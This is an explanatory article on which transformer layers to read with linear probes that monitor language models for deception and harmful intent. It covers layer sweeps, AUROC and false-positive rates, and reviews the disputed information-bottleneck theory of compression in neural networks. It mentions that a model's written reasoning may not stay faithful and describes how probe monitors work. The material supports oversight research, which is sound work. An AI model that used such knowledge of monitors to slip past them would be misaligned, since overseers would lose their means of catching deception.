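# Choosing which layers of a neural network to monitor for deception and harmful intent, and what theories of compression say about the choice

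## What a probe reads, and why a layer has to be chosen

A safety probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes text, and returns a score for a property such as deception or harmful intent. Developers use probes as monitors: when the score passes a threshold, a person or a second system reviews the exchange. The usual alternative is another language model that reads the text. Such monitors take a lot of computation to run, and the strongest of them depend on the monitored model's written reasoning, which may not stay a faithful record of what the model is doing. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) gives both as reasons to monitor the model's internals instead. A probe adds almost no computation because it reuses what the model computes anyway, as *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and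 Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) points out. In *Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 workshop paper, simple probes were competitive with strong text classifiers, including on false alarms.

A language model has many layers, and its activations change from one to the next, so whoever builds a probe has to choose which layer it reads. That choice can determine whether the monitor works. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained deception probes at successive layers. Accuracy was near 50%, which is chance, in the early layers, peaked in the middle, and declined slightly towards the end. One proposed explanation for such results is that deep networks compress their input in the middle layers, discarding noise and keeping what matters. Researchers disagree about whether networks do this, and in what sense.

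### From tokens to hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, from about a dozen to over a hundred. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96 layers.

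Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: at each token it computes a set of weights over that token and all earlier ones, and brings in a weighted mixture of what it finds there. A small feed-forward network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), then works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the step in a simplified form:

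h(ℓ+1, t) = h(ℓ, t) + Attention(ℓ, t) + MLP(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the vector at layer ℓ and token position t. The equation leaves out the rescaling that real models apply before each part, and in many models the MLP acts on the vector after attention has added to it.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and the output of every earlier layer. A probe reads a hidden state, which is the stream's value at one position after one layer. Because each layer adds to the stream, information that one layer writes stays there until a later layer removes it, so neighbouring layers often serve a probe about equally well. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do remove what earlier ones wrote. After the last layer, the model converts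 the hidden state at the final position into probabilities for the next token. The late layers therefore have to prepare that prediction, which doesn't require them to keep a clear record of whether the text is a lie.

The token a probe reads matters as well as the layer. A token's hidden state can draw only on that token and the ones before it. Many models start the text with a special marker, the beginning-of-sequence token. It can attend only to itself, so, as *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains, attention processes it in the same way whatever the prompt. A probe that read this token would give no information about the conversation. Other tokens still attend to it heavily. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that it drew almost 80% of all attention in a typical prompt to Llama 405B, a large model from Meta. They argue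 that it gives attention a harmless target, which keeps deep models from blending their tokens together.

### The linear probe

A prompt of 1,000 tokens in a 96-layer model produces 96,000 hidden states. The standard safety probe reads one of them. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the tool for image classifiers, and its two-class version has the formula

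score = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The vector w holds one weight for each entry of the hidden state h, and b is a single number. The product w·h multiplies each entry by its weight and adds up the results, which amounts to measuring how far h extends along the direction w. The sigmoid function σ maps the total, w·h + b, to a number between 0 and 1, so a total of 0 becomes 0.5 and a total of 3 becomes about 0.95.

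To train the probe, a developer collects examples with known labels, say 1 for a lie and 0 for an honest answer, runs the model on them and saves the hidden states at the chosen layer. Logistic regression then adjusts w and b to minimise the average of −log(score) over the lies and −log(1 − score) over the honest answers. This problem is convex, so the fitting cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. The model's weights stay fixed. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers, which measure temperature at many places without changing it.

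A probe can separate its training examples by accident, because a hidden state may have thousands of entries and a labelled dataset only hundreds of examples. Tillman and Mossing guarded against this with a penalty on large weights. A cruder alternative, which leaves much less room for accident, is to use the difference between the two classes' average hidden states as w. Neither remedy helps if the classes differ in some irrelevant way. In the prompts assembled for Llorente-Saguer's (2026) *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, almost all the harmful ones ended in a full stop and most of the harmless ones did not. Had the punctuation been left in, a probe could have separated the two classes almost perfectly by detecting full stops.

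The developer also has to choose a read position, the token or tokens whose hidden states the probe reads. A common choice is the last token, which can draw on everything before it. Other probes take the maximum or average of each hidden-state entry over all the tokens. Tillman and Mossing found that averaging did substantially worse than reading the last token. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that false statements in generated answers were easier to detect at the end of the first sentence than at the end of the whole answer. Llorente-Saguer fitted two harm directions at the same layer, one from the maximum over tokens and one from the last token, and found them 73 degrees apart, though both worked as detectors. So a statement like "harm is readable at layer 15" is incomplete without a read position, and the best layer for one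 position need not be the best for another.

The direct way to compare layers is a layer sweep, which trains the same kind of probe at every layer, or at many, and compares the scores. Llorente-Saguer fit a direction at each layer on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, picked the layer using another 50 of each, and kept separate data for the final test, repeating the selection for each read position. To compare models of different sizes, researchers give relative depth, a layer's position as a percentage of the total, so layer 16 of 32 and layer 48 of 96 are both at 50%. Comparing layers this way relies on the hypothesis that transformers stretch the same sequence of operations over however many layers they have.

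Sweeps can reveal large gaps between layers. In three variants of Qwen2.5, a small model from Alibaba, Llorente-Saguer's linear directions scored below 0.80 across layers 2 to 20, on a scale where 0.5 is chance, and at least 0.97 at the best layer. A different score, based on the angle of the hidden state rather than how far it extends along a direction, stayed above 0.95 through the same weak layers. Those layers therefore contained the information, but the linear probe could not extract it.

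### Scoring a monitor of rare events

That scale is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the probe scores a random positive example, such as a lie, higher than a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, which makes it useful for sweeps, but a working monitor needs one. The monitor's false-positive rate is the share of harmless examples it flags at a given threshold.

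Suppose a service handles 100,000 requests a day and 100 of them are harmful. A monitor that catches 95% of the harmful requests with a false-positive rate of 10% raises 95 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If a higher threshold cuts the false-positive rate to 1% and the monitor still catches 80%, it raises 80 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so about one in thirteen is real. People might manage to review that many. When harmful requests are rare, nearly all alarms come from harmless requests, so only the part of the curve with very few false positives matters in practice.

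AUROC averages over the whole curve and can hide differences at low false-positive rates. Llorente-Saguer compared two ways of fitting a harm direction across 12 models. Their mean AUROCs were 0.982 and 0.975, but at a 1% false-positive rate the first caught 79.7% of harmful prompts and the second 70.6%. A dedicated safety classifier with an AUROC of 0.94 caught only 30%. Two layers with similar AUROCs in a sweep could differ in the same way. Checking this takes more harmless data than many sweeps have. With 50 harmless validation prompts, as in Llorente-Saguer's study, a single false alarm moves the false-positive rate by two percentage points, which is too coarse for choosing a layer by its performance at 1%.

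### Information, and two senses of compression

The theoretical case for the middle layers begins with mutual information, Shannon's measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For variables X and Y,

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = Σ p(x,y) log [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

where H(X) is the entropy of X, the uncertainty about it beforehand, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. If half of a model's answers are lies, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether a given answer is one. A hidden state that settles the matter carries one bit about it. One that allows a correct guess nine times in ten, with errors equally likely in both directions, carries about 0.53 bits.

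Mutual information ignores how hard the information is to extract. Any reversible scrambling of a hidden state leaves it unchanged, though the scrambling may ruin a linear probe. Alain and Bengio illustrated the point with a photograph of a lion and the same image file printed as raw code: the code contains at least as much information, but only the photograph would help someone in time to run. A theorem, the data processing inequality, makes the contrast sharper. If Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), so in a plain chain of layers no layer can know more about the input than the one before it. Probes nevertheless improved with depth. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, Alain and Bengio's probe error fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last. Deeper layers held no more information about the image, but held it in a more convenient form. (In a transformer the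 theorem applies to all positions taken together. A single position can gain information, since attention brings it in from elsewhere.)

"Compression" has two meanings in this literature, which writers often conflate. The first concerns how one layer changes during training. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, reported that a layer first gains information about the labels and then, in a much longer phase, loses information about the input. Armano (2025), in *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons*, summarises the objections, including that this loss of information depends on the activation function (the nonlinear step inside each unit) and on the method used to estimate mutual information. The second meaning concerns how representations change from layer to layer in a single trained model. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025),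 in *Layer by Layer*, measured a different quantity, an entropy that is low when a few directions dominate the hidden states, and found that it dips in the middle layers of many language models.

The papers share an author and a vocabulary, which may be why the two claims get confused, but neither implies the other. A layer's loss of information during training does not show how it compares with its neighbours in the finished model, which is the one a developer has to monitor. In a plain chain of layers, mutual information can only fall or stay level with depth, so the last layer would be the most compressed, not a middle one. The mid-depth dip does compare layers, but it describes the overall shape of the hidden states, not what they contain about lying. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) traces the dip to extreme values at the beginning-of-sequence token, where it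 would make no sense to apply a probe.

### Theory, sweep or no single layer

So does any measure of compression predict where probes work, and if not, what should the choice of layer rest on?

Theory may be able to identify which layer to use. The most encouraging evidence comes from Skean and colleagues, who found that some intermediate layer beat the last one on nearly all of 32 text-embedding tasks. The best layer was often near mid-depth, roughly where the entropy dips. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) cites the dip in support of a rule of using layers between 50% and 85% of depth for a related kind of activation. But the dip as cited there runs from about 20% to 85%, which rules out few layers, and the lower bound of 50% came from test results and another study. To be useful, a theory would have to pick out, without labels, the same layer as a sweep, and do so on new models and tasks.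 Wang and colleagues tried several measures for choosing a layer without labels in hallucination detection. They found none of the existing ones reliable, though a new one of their own did well.

Most developers instead choose a layer by running a sweep. Tillman and Mossing tried several evenly spaced layers of a GPT-4o model, found the best results at about 75% of depth, and used that layer for everything else. A sweep needs no theory, only labelled examples, but its weakness is that the result depends on those examples. Wang and colleagues found that the best layer was always an intermediate one but varied substantially between datasets and models. A sweep on staged lies may well pick a layer that is not the best for real ones.

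A probe can also read several layers instead of one. Hollinsworth and colleagues' deception probes read six layers, spaced evenly from 30% to 90% of the network's depth, and training set the weight of each layer. This still required choosing a range, which excluded the first 30% and the last 10%.

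## A small tanh network that appeared to compress, and a ReLU network that did not

The claim that neural networks compress their input goes back to the information bottleneck, a rule that Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed in 1999 for deciding what a summary of some data should keep. Call the input X, the label Y and the summary T. In a neural network, T is the vector of activations in one layer. The rule is to choose the T that minimises

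I(X;T) − βI(T;Y)

I(X;T) is the number of bits the layer keeps about the input, and I(T;Y) is the number it keeps about the label. The constant β sets how much weight a bit about the label gets relative to a bit about the input. When β is close to zero, the best T maps every input to the same point and keeps no information. When β is large, T should keep whatever helps predict Y, but keeping any other detail of X still counts against it. For example, a good summary of photographs for telling cats from dogs would keep the shape of the ears and drop the colour of the sofa.

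The information plane plots these two quantities, with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical one. Each layer is a point that traces a path during training, moving up as the layer gains information about the label and left as it loses information about the input. A compression phase is a stretch of training in which layers move left.

### Two phases in a tanh network

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby plotted these paths for a fully connected network whose layers were 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units wide. The input was 12 binary digits, and all 4,096 possible inputs were equally likely, so X contained 12 bits. The label had two values, and the input determined it almost completely, with I(X;Y) at about 0.99 bits. A layer could therefore drop about 11 of the 12 bits and still predict the label almost perfectly.

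Each unit computed a weighted sum of its inputs and passed it through tanh, an S-shaped function that is nearly straight around zero and flattens out at −1 and 1. To turn activations into bits, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each unit's output fell into. A layer keeps all 12 bits if each of the 4,096 inputs gives it a different list of bin numbers, and fewer if many inputs share a list.

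They trained 50 copies of the network from different random starting weights, using 85% of the inputs. The layers gained information about the label during the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), then lost information about the input over the thousands of epochs that followed. The layers nearest the output compressed fastest.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that deep networks train in these two phases, and that compression is largely why they avoid overfitting (doing well on the training examples but badly on new ones). They attributed the compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which computes each update of the weights from a small random batch of examples. Early in training, most batches move the weights in similar directions. After about 350 epochs, the error was small, the differences between the batches' updates outweighed what they had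 in common, and the weights began to move randomly. On their account, this random movement makes the weights as disordered as a low error allows, which maximises H(X|T), the remaining uncertainty about the input. Because H(X) is fixed, I(X;T) must then fall.

When they trained on only 5% of the inputs, the compression phase also removed information about the label, and they attributed most of the overfitting to that phase. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they used a larger network and checked only that its updates became noisy in the same way, without measuring the information in it.

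### Replacing tanh with ReLU

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019; first published as a conference paper in 2018) tested all of these claims in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*. They reran the original code and got the same two phases, then replaced tanh with ReLU, which outputs zero for any negative sum and leaves positive sums unchanged. ReLU has no upper limit, so they trained the network first, found the smallest and largest activations during training, and divided that range into 100 equal bins. Information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer, and the network still generalised well.

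The difference might have come from the small network or the coarse bins, so they also trained larger networks on MNIST, with layers of 784, 1,024, 20, 20, 20 and 10 units. Instead of sorting activations into bins, they used a kernel density estimator, which treats the activations as if a little Gaussian noise had been added. The tanh layers compressed. In the ReLU network, only the last layer did, and it was made of sigmoid units, whose output levels off at both 0 and 1.

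The MNIST results come from a single training run, but the small network showed the same pattern over 50 runs. Saxe and colleagues also trained that network with softsign, x/(1 + |x|), which flattens at both ends but more slowly than tanh, and with softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), a smoothed ReLU. The network compressed modestly with softsign and not at all with softplus. Compression appeared when the activation function flattened at both ends, and it was weaker when the flattening was more gradual.

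### The one-unit model

Saxe and colleagues explained this with a model small enough to work through by hand. A single unit receives a number X from the standard normal distribution, multiplies it by a weight w and applies its activation function, so h = f(wX). T is the bin that h falls into. X determines T completely, so H(T|X) is zero and

I(X;T) = H(T) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that h lands in bin i.

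Take tanh with four equal bins, whose edges are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Since tanh(0.549) = 0.5, h lands in one of the two inner bins when X lies between −0.549/w and 0.549/w. For w = 10 that interval is ±0.0549, which covers 4.4% of a standard normal distribution. Each inner bin then has probability 0.022 and each outer bin 0.478, and

H(T) = −2(0.022 log₂ 0.022) − 2(0.478 log₂ 0.478) ≈ 0.24 + 1.02 = 1.26 bits

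The same calculation for other weights gives:

| Weight w | Share of inputs in the two inner bins | Binned information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost 100% | 1.00 bits |
| 0.8 | 51% | 2.00 bits |
| 10 | 4.4% | 1.26 bits |
| 100 | 0.4% | 1.04 bits |

At w = 0.1 every activation is close to zero, so the bins give only the sign of X, which is one bit. At w = 0.8 the activations spread almost evenly over the four bins, which gives the maximum of two bits. As w increases further, more inputs fall on the flat ends of tanh, until the bins again give little more than the sign.

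A tanh network goes through the same sequence during training. Its weights start small and have to grow, because tanh is almost linear around zero and a network of linear units can compute only linear functions. In the one-unit model, growth in w alone makes the binned information rise and then fall, even though the unit has no label to learn and its weight does not change randomly.

The unit also loses no information about X, because tanh is reversible and the exact value of h identifies X at every w. The loss comes entirely from the rounding. Without rounding, the mutual information in a deterministic network like this one is generally infinite.

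With ReLU and bins of a fixed width b, all negative inputs give h = 0 and share the first bin with the small positive ones. At w = b, the first bin holds 84% of the inputs and the second 14%, and the information is about 0.73 bits. At w = 4b, the first bin holds 60%, the rest are spread over a dozen or so bins, and the information is about 2.1 bits. As w grows further, half of the inputs stay at zero and the other half spread over more and more bins, so each doubling of w eventually adds about half a bit.

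A layer might compress in ways that don't appear in a single unit. Several units could come to duplicate one another, or the layer could ignore some directions of its input. Saxe and colleagues looked for such effects in deep linear networks, whose units output their weighted sums unchanged, and found no compression there either. Estimation error can't explain this result, because the mutual information in these networks has an exact formula once one assumes a certain amount of noise in the activations.

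### Generalisation, randomness and irrelevant inputs

None of the linear networks compressed, but some generalised well and others overfitted badly. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed and overfitted, while the original tanh network had compressed and generalised. So in these small networks, compression was neither necessary for generalisation nor enough to produce it.

To test the role of randomness, Saxe and colleagues trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, which computes each update from the whole training set, without random sampling. The tanh networks compressed about as much as before, and the ReLU networks still did not compress. The updates also shifted from agreement to noise in networks that never compressed, including the ReLU network on MNIST. This weakens the MNIST check by Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, who had taken the shift as a sign that compression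 would follow.

Saxe and colleagues also found a gap in the theoretical argument. Random wandering would make the weights disordered across many training runs, but H(X|T) measures the uncertainty over which input produced a given activation in one trained network. There is no general reason why disorder in the weights should maximise that uncertainty.

Their last experiment is the most relevant to probes. To examine the idea that a network must discard noise to generalise, they trained a deep linear network on a task in which 30 inputs determined the answer and 70 were irrelevant. The network's total information about the input did not fall. Its information about the 30 relevant inputs rose strongly, while its information about the 70 irrelevant ones rose at first and then fell. That fall happened while the network was fitting the task, not in a separate phase afterwards.

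A network can therefore discard irrelevant information while I(X;T) stays level or rises. A deception probe depends on whether a layer retains one particular fact about the input, and in what form. So total information about the input seems to be a poor guide to where such a probe would work, even if one could measure it perfectly, though Saxe and colleagues did not study probes.

### What carries over to language models

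Later experiments broadly support the link between tanh and compression, at least for fixed bins. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, repeated the comparison with tanh, ReLU, leaky ReLU, softplus and Swish. By the standard measure, only the tanh network compressed. They also saw little or no compression in ResNets (networks with residual connections) with 20 to 110 layers. Both results are for the final layer only.

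However, *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks*, a 2019 study of image networks, found no compression phase even with tanh. In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) adapted the bins to each layer's activations and found that networks with Swish compressed too. So the apparent effect of the activation function depends partly on how the activations are binned.

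Current language models don't use tanh in their MLPs. *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) traces the change from GELU, once the standard choice, to Swish and then SwiGLU. SwiGLU is now the most widely used gated design, according to *Prox* (2026), which lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among the models that have it. The definitions are:

GELU(z) = z·Φ(z)

SiLU(z) = z·σ(z)

MLP(x) = (xW_up ⊙ SiLU(xW_gate)) W_down

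Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, σ is the sigmoid, and SiLU is another name for the usual form of Swish. The last line is a SwiGLU MLP, which computes two sets of weighted sums from x, applies SiLU to one set, multiplies the two sets entry by entry (⊙), and multiplies the result by a final matrix.

GELU and SiLU are close to a smoothed ReLU. SiLU(−10) is about −0.0005 and SiLU(10) is about 9.9995, so large negative sums end up near zero and large positive ones pass through almost unchanged. SwiGLU is even less like tanh, because its output is a product that can grow roughly as the square of a large input (*PowLU*, 2026). Some models use other functions without an upper limit, such as the squared ReLU in the Nemotron-3 architecture (*Training nGPT*, 2026).

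There is at least one exception. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a SwiGLU that is clamped to keep training stable, with its linear factor held between −10 and 10 and its gate held to at most 10. These units have limits on both sides, but the tanh effect requires most activations to sit at the limits, and a clamp meant for outliers probably affects few activations.

The mechanism of the one-unit model therefore should not operate in most current language models. This is an inference from the shapes of the activation functions. Westphal and colleagues tested Swish, one ingredient of SwiGLU, but not SwiGLU itself.

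A second reason to expect little carry-over is that a probe reads a different part of the network. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured the outputs of the tanh units. In a transformer, the activation function sits inside the MLP, but a probe reads the residual stream, which would not saturate even if the MLP's units did. *What do your logits know?* (2026) also notes that residual connections tend to inhibit compression.

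The warning about measurement does apply to language models. In the one-unit model, the binned information changed only because the activations grew. Hidden states in language models also vary in size, most of all when there is a massive activation, a state whose norm is hundreds or thousands of times that of the others. An estimate with fixed bins or fixed noise could therefore differ between two layers only because their hidden states differ in size.

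Language models may still compress during training. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) tested this on OLMo2, a family of open models with published checkpoints from throughout training. They rescaled every hidden state to length 1 and estimated information from how the states spread over a set of random directions. In the models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, information about the input rose and then slowly fell, much as Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had predicted. In the model with 1 billion parameters, it rose but the model did not compress meaningfully afterwards. The rescaling should rule out an effect that comes only from growing activations, so saturation is not an obvious explanation for the compression in the larger models.

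Conklin and colleagues also revived the link between compression and performance. Across 47 open models, those that kept more information about the following text per bit of information about the input tended to score higher on benchmarks (r = 0.52). This correlation doesn't establish that compression causes the better scores. The results also give no reason to probe one layer rather than another, because they are averaged over all of a model's layers.

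## How the choice of estimator decides whether compression is seen

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's falling curves and Saxe and colleagues' rising curves both plotted estimates of I(X;T). The exact value would have barely changed during training, because in a network without random components it hardly depends on the weights.

If the input is continuous, each further binary digit of a unit's output gives roughly one more bit about the input. An exact real number has infinitely many digits, so the mutual information I(X;T) is infinite before, during and after training. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) cites a proof of this for tanh, sigmoid and leaky ReLU (which shrinks negative sums instead of setting them to zero).

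Researchers often avoid the infinity by treating the dataset as the whole population, with N equally likely inputs. Two different inputs almost never produce exactly the same activations, so T identifies the input and I(X;T) equals log₂ N bits. The original experiment had 4,096 inputs, so I(X;T) is 12 bits in every tanh layer at every epoch. ReLU layers can lose some of this information because ReLU is not reversible. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2019) recomputed the tanh curves with smaller and smaller bins, and the curves converged on 12 bits, so the fall came from the rounding, as in the one-unit model.

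### What the bins measure

The rounding still responds to something real. Take one tanh unit and eight inputs, four from each of two classes. Early in training, the outputs are −0.7, −0.5, −0.3 and −0.1 for one class and 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 for the other. Later the unit saturates, and the outputs are −0.97, −0.95, −0.93 and −0.91 for one class and the same numbers with a plus sign for the other. The information about the input is then:

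| Outputs | Bins 0.2 wide | Bins 0.01 wide | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, spread out | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Late, clustered by class | 1 bit | 3 bits | 3 bits |

The unit appears to compress with the wide bins but not with the narrow ones. Only the geometry has changed, with the outputs of each class moving closer together. Dividing the eight early outputs by 100 also lowers the wide-bin estimate to 1 bit, because they then all fall into the two bins next to zero. Geiger calls both effects, clustering and shrinking, geometric compression.

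Kernel density estimates, which Saxe and colleagues used alongside binning, depend on geometry in the same way. If the N inputs produce activations t₁ to t_N, an upper bound on the estimate is

−(1/N) Σᵢ log [ (1/N) Σⱼ exp(−‖tᵢ − tⱼ‖² / 2σ²) ]

The bound depends on the activations only through the distances between them, and σ, the size of the imagined noise, has the same role as the bin width. The bound is zero if all the activations coincide and log N if they all lie many σ apart.

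Binning fails in the opposite direction in wide layers. Goldfeld and colleagues gave each unit of a convolutional network (an image network that applies the same small filters across the whole picture) only two bins. The estimate for 10,000 images of handwritten digits still stayed near its maximum of 13.3 bits in every layer throughout training, because the layers had so many units that almost every image produced its own combination of bins. Hidden states in language models are also wide, so a binned estimate would probably stay near its maximum there too.

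Binning also makes it hard to compare layers, which matters more for probes than the question of training phases. Binned estimates of information can rise with depth even in a plain chain of layers, where the exact information cannot. Geiger describes a network with hidden layers of 12, 3, 2, 12, 2 and 2 units in which the estimate for the fourth layer was above that for the third throughout training, because 12 units have more combinations of bins than 2. Layer width may also explain the steady decline with depth in the original network, whose layers become narrower towards the output.

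### The original network measured in other ways

Several groups responded by building better estimators, or by changing the network so that the exact value became informative.

Chelombiev and colleagues kept the bins but redrew them for every layer at every epoch, so that each bin held the same number of distinct activation values. With one fixed range, all of a layer's activations sometimes fell into the lowest bin, because the largest activation in a ReLU network could differ a hundredfold between layers and epochs.

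Goldfeld and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every hidden unit's output, both in training and in use, which makes I(X;T) finite and dependent on the weights. Small amounts of noise barely affected accuracy. A convolutional network misclassified about 50 of the 10,000 digits without noise and 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, but 2,200 with noise of standard deviation 0.5. The drawback is that the estimate needs many samples. Their theorem guaranteed an estimation error of about a tenth of the plotted range only with 4 billion samples, but they used 4 million after checking that more made no difference.

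Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, trained networks whose units could output only 256 different values (8 bits), and computed the information exactly by counting, without an estimator. This is still rounding, but the network itself uses the rounded values, so any information that disappears is also lost to the later layers.

All these groups measured the small network from the original experiment, or a close copy:

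| Method | Hidden layers with tanh | Hidden layers with ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed bins | Compression | No compression |
| Adaptive bins | Compression, stronger than with any other function | Compression from some starting weights, none on average |
| Real noise | Compression | Almost none |
| Exact, 8-bit units | Compression in the last hidden layer only | No compression |

Despite the dispute, no method found a compression phase in the average ReLU network, though individual networks varied. Chelombiev and colleagues trained 50 ReLU networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Some compressed first and fitted the labels afterwards, some only fitted, and in some the hidden layers barely changed. A penalty on large weights made ReLU networks compress strongly late in training. Geiger suggests that such a penalty switches many units off, which has an effect similar to saturation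 in tanh.

Exact computation confirms that the last hidden layer of the tanh network compressed, so the original result was not purely an artefact of binning. But the earlier hidden layers kept nearly all 12 bits throughout, and the compression Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby saw there depended on their 30 coarse bins. Lorenzen and colleagues got results closer to the original ones when they limited the units to 16 values, but that network also fitted the data worse. This suggests that coarse bins leave out information the network uses.

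The output layer compressed in every experiment that Lorenzen and colleagues ran. This is expected in a classifier, because the outputs for each class become nearly identical as the network becomes more confident. Chelombiev and colleagues found that compression was associated with higher accuracy only in this layer.

### Compression as clustering

Goldfeld and colleagues found that when there is real noise, the information falls because outputs merge. They trained a single tanh unit on four inputs, with −3, −1 and 1 in one class and 3 in the other. The information rises at first, as in Saxe and colleagues' one-unit model, while the weight grows from zero and the outputs move apart. Then tanh pushes the three outputs of the first class towards its lower limit. Two of them merge at around epoch 1,000 and the third joins them at around epoch 10,000, and the information dips each time.

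With more noise, the three outputs are indistinguishable from the start, so the information only rises as the two classes separate. The noise level therefore determines whether compression appears, much as the bin width does, even though the noise is now part of the network.

In the full network, the information in each layer rose and fell as the activations spread out and clustered, and the binned estimate rose and fell with it. To test whether saturation caused the compression, Goldfeld and colleagues retrained the tanh network with a penalty that kept its weights close to orthonormal. Most units then stayed away from their limits, no tight clusters formed, and the compression almost disappeared. The retrained network reached 98% test accuracy, compared with 97% for the network that compressed. The compressing network's test loss also began to rise late in training. This is only one pair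 of networks, but the result goes against the idea that compression produces generalisation.

Clustering can also occur without saturation. Unlike the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues, a version with purely linear units compressed because its narrow layers projected the data onto fewer dimensions. A two-unit leaky ReLU network also compressed, with starting weights that Goldfeld and colleagues chose to show that this can happen.

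Clustering should matter more for probing than the number of bits does. When a layer gathers the inputs of each class into a tight group, a linear probe can separate those classes easily. But in these experiments, the network had learned to tell those classes apart. Language models aren't trained to sort lies from honest answers, so a layer could cluster its hidden states by topic or by likely next word and leave lies and honest answers mixed together. Conklin and colleagues' results on language models should be interpreted with the same caution, since rescaling every hidden state to length 1 rules out shrinking as an explanation but not clustering.

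### Larger image networks

Wickstrøm and colleagues used a kernel method to analyze VGG16, an image network with 16 layers. As Geiger describes it, the method computes how similar the activations are for every pair of inputs, arranges the similarities in a matrix, and takes the entropy of the matrix's eigenvalues. If the inputs form ten tight, well-separated clusters of equal size, the matrix has about ten large eigenvalues and the entropy is about log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. Skean and colleagues reported that an entropy of the same family dips at mid-depth in language models.

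In VGG16, trained on small photographs from ten classes, the deeper layers first fitted the labels and then compressed. In a smaller convolutional network, only the output layer compressed. A fully connected network with layers of 1,000, 20, 20 and 20 units compressed with both tanh and ReLU, although Saxe and colleagues had found no compression in the hidden ReLU layers of an almost identical network. Yu and colleagues found no compression when they applied an earlier kernel method to a convolutional network with sigmoid units, even though sigmoids saturate at both ends. Other researchers have since criticised that method's rule for setting the kernel width.

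The number of samples that an estimator needs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*, Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2023) therefore reduced the images and the layer outputs to four numbers each before applying an estimator based on the distances between nearest neighbours. This worked well on synthetic images with a known amount of shared information. In a five-layer convolutional network for handwritten digits, with a little noise added, they found no clear large-scale compression phase, but several smaller phases of fitting and compression, whose number seemed to vary from layer to layer. The first compression began when the network's error started to fall faster, which one would not expect of a slow phase that follows fitting.

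They proved that their method can fail, because the linear reduction that best reconstructs the data can still discard everything the data reveal about a second variable. The directions with the most variance need not be the informative ones. Four numbers are also few for these digits, whose intrinsic dimension earlier work had estimated at 12 or 13. Any summary of hidden states that keeps only the directions with the most variance could likewise miss a signal of deception that lies in a direction with little variance.

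### Geiger's verdict and the defence of the theory

Geiger's review tabulates 20 sets of experiments, of which six found compression, five did not, and nine had mixed results. The activation function alone does not explain the split. Gabrié and colleagues, for example, used a method from statistical physics and saw information fall in networks that mixed linear and ReLU layers, but the fall did not coincide with better generalisation. Results also differ when the information is computed exactly. Raj and colleagues studied binary networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1, and saw the layers fit and compress at the same time. Nguyen and Choi found no compression in networks of random binary units, even when they trained the networks to reduce the information.

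Geiger concludes that results from different estimators cannot contradict or confirm one another, because the plots show different quantities under the same axis labels. In deterministic networks, the falling curves are usually compatible with clustering or shrinking, but they cannot show a loss of information that the exact value rules out. Six of the 20 entries argue against a causal link between compression and generalisation, and Geiger judges the evidence for a link less convincing than the evidence against one. Many convolutional networks keep almost every image distinguishable at every layer and still classify well. Goldfeld and colleagues' regularised network shows that geometric compression isn't necessary for good classification either, though tight clusters by class may well be sufficient.

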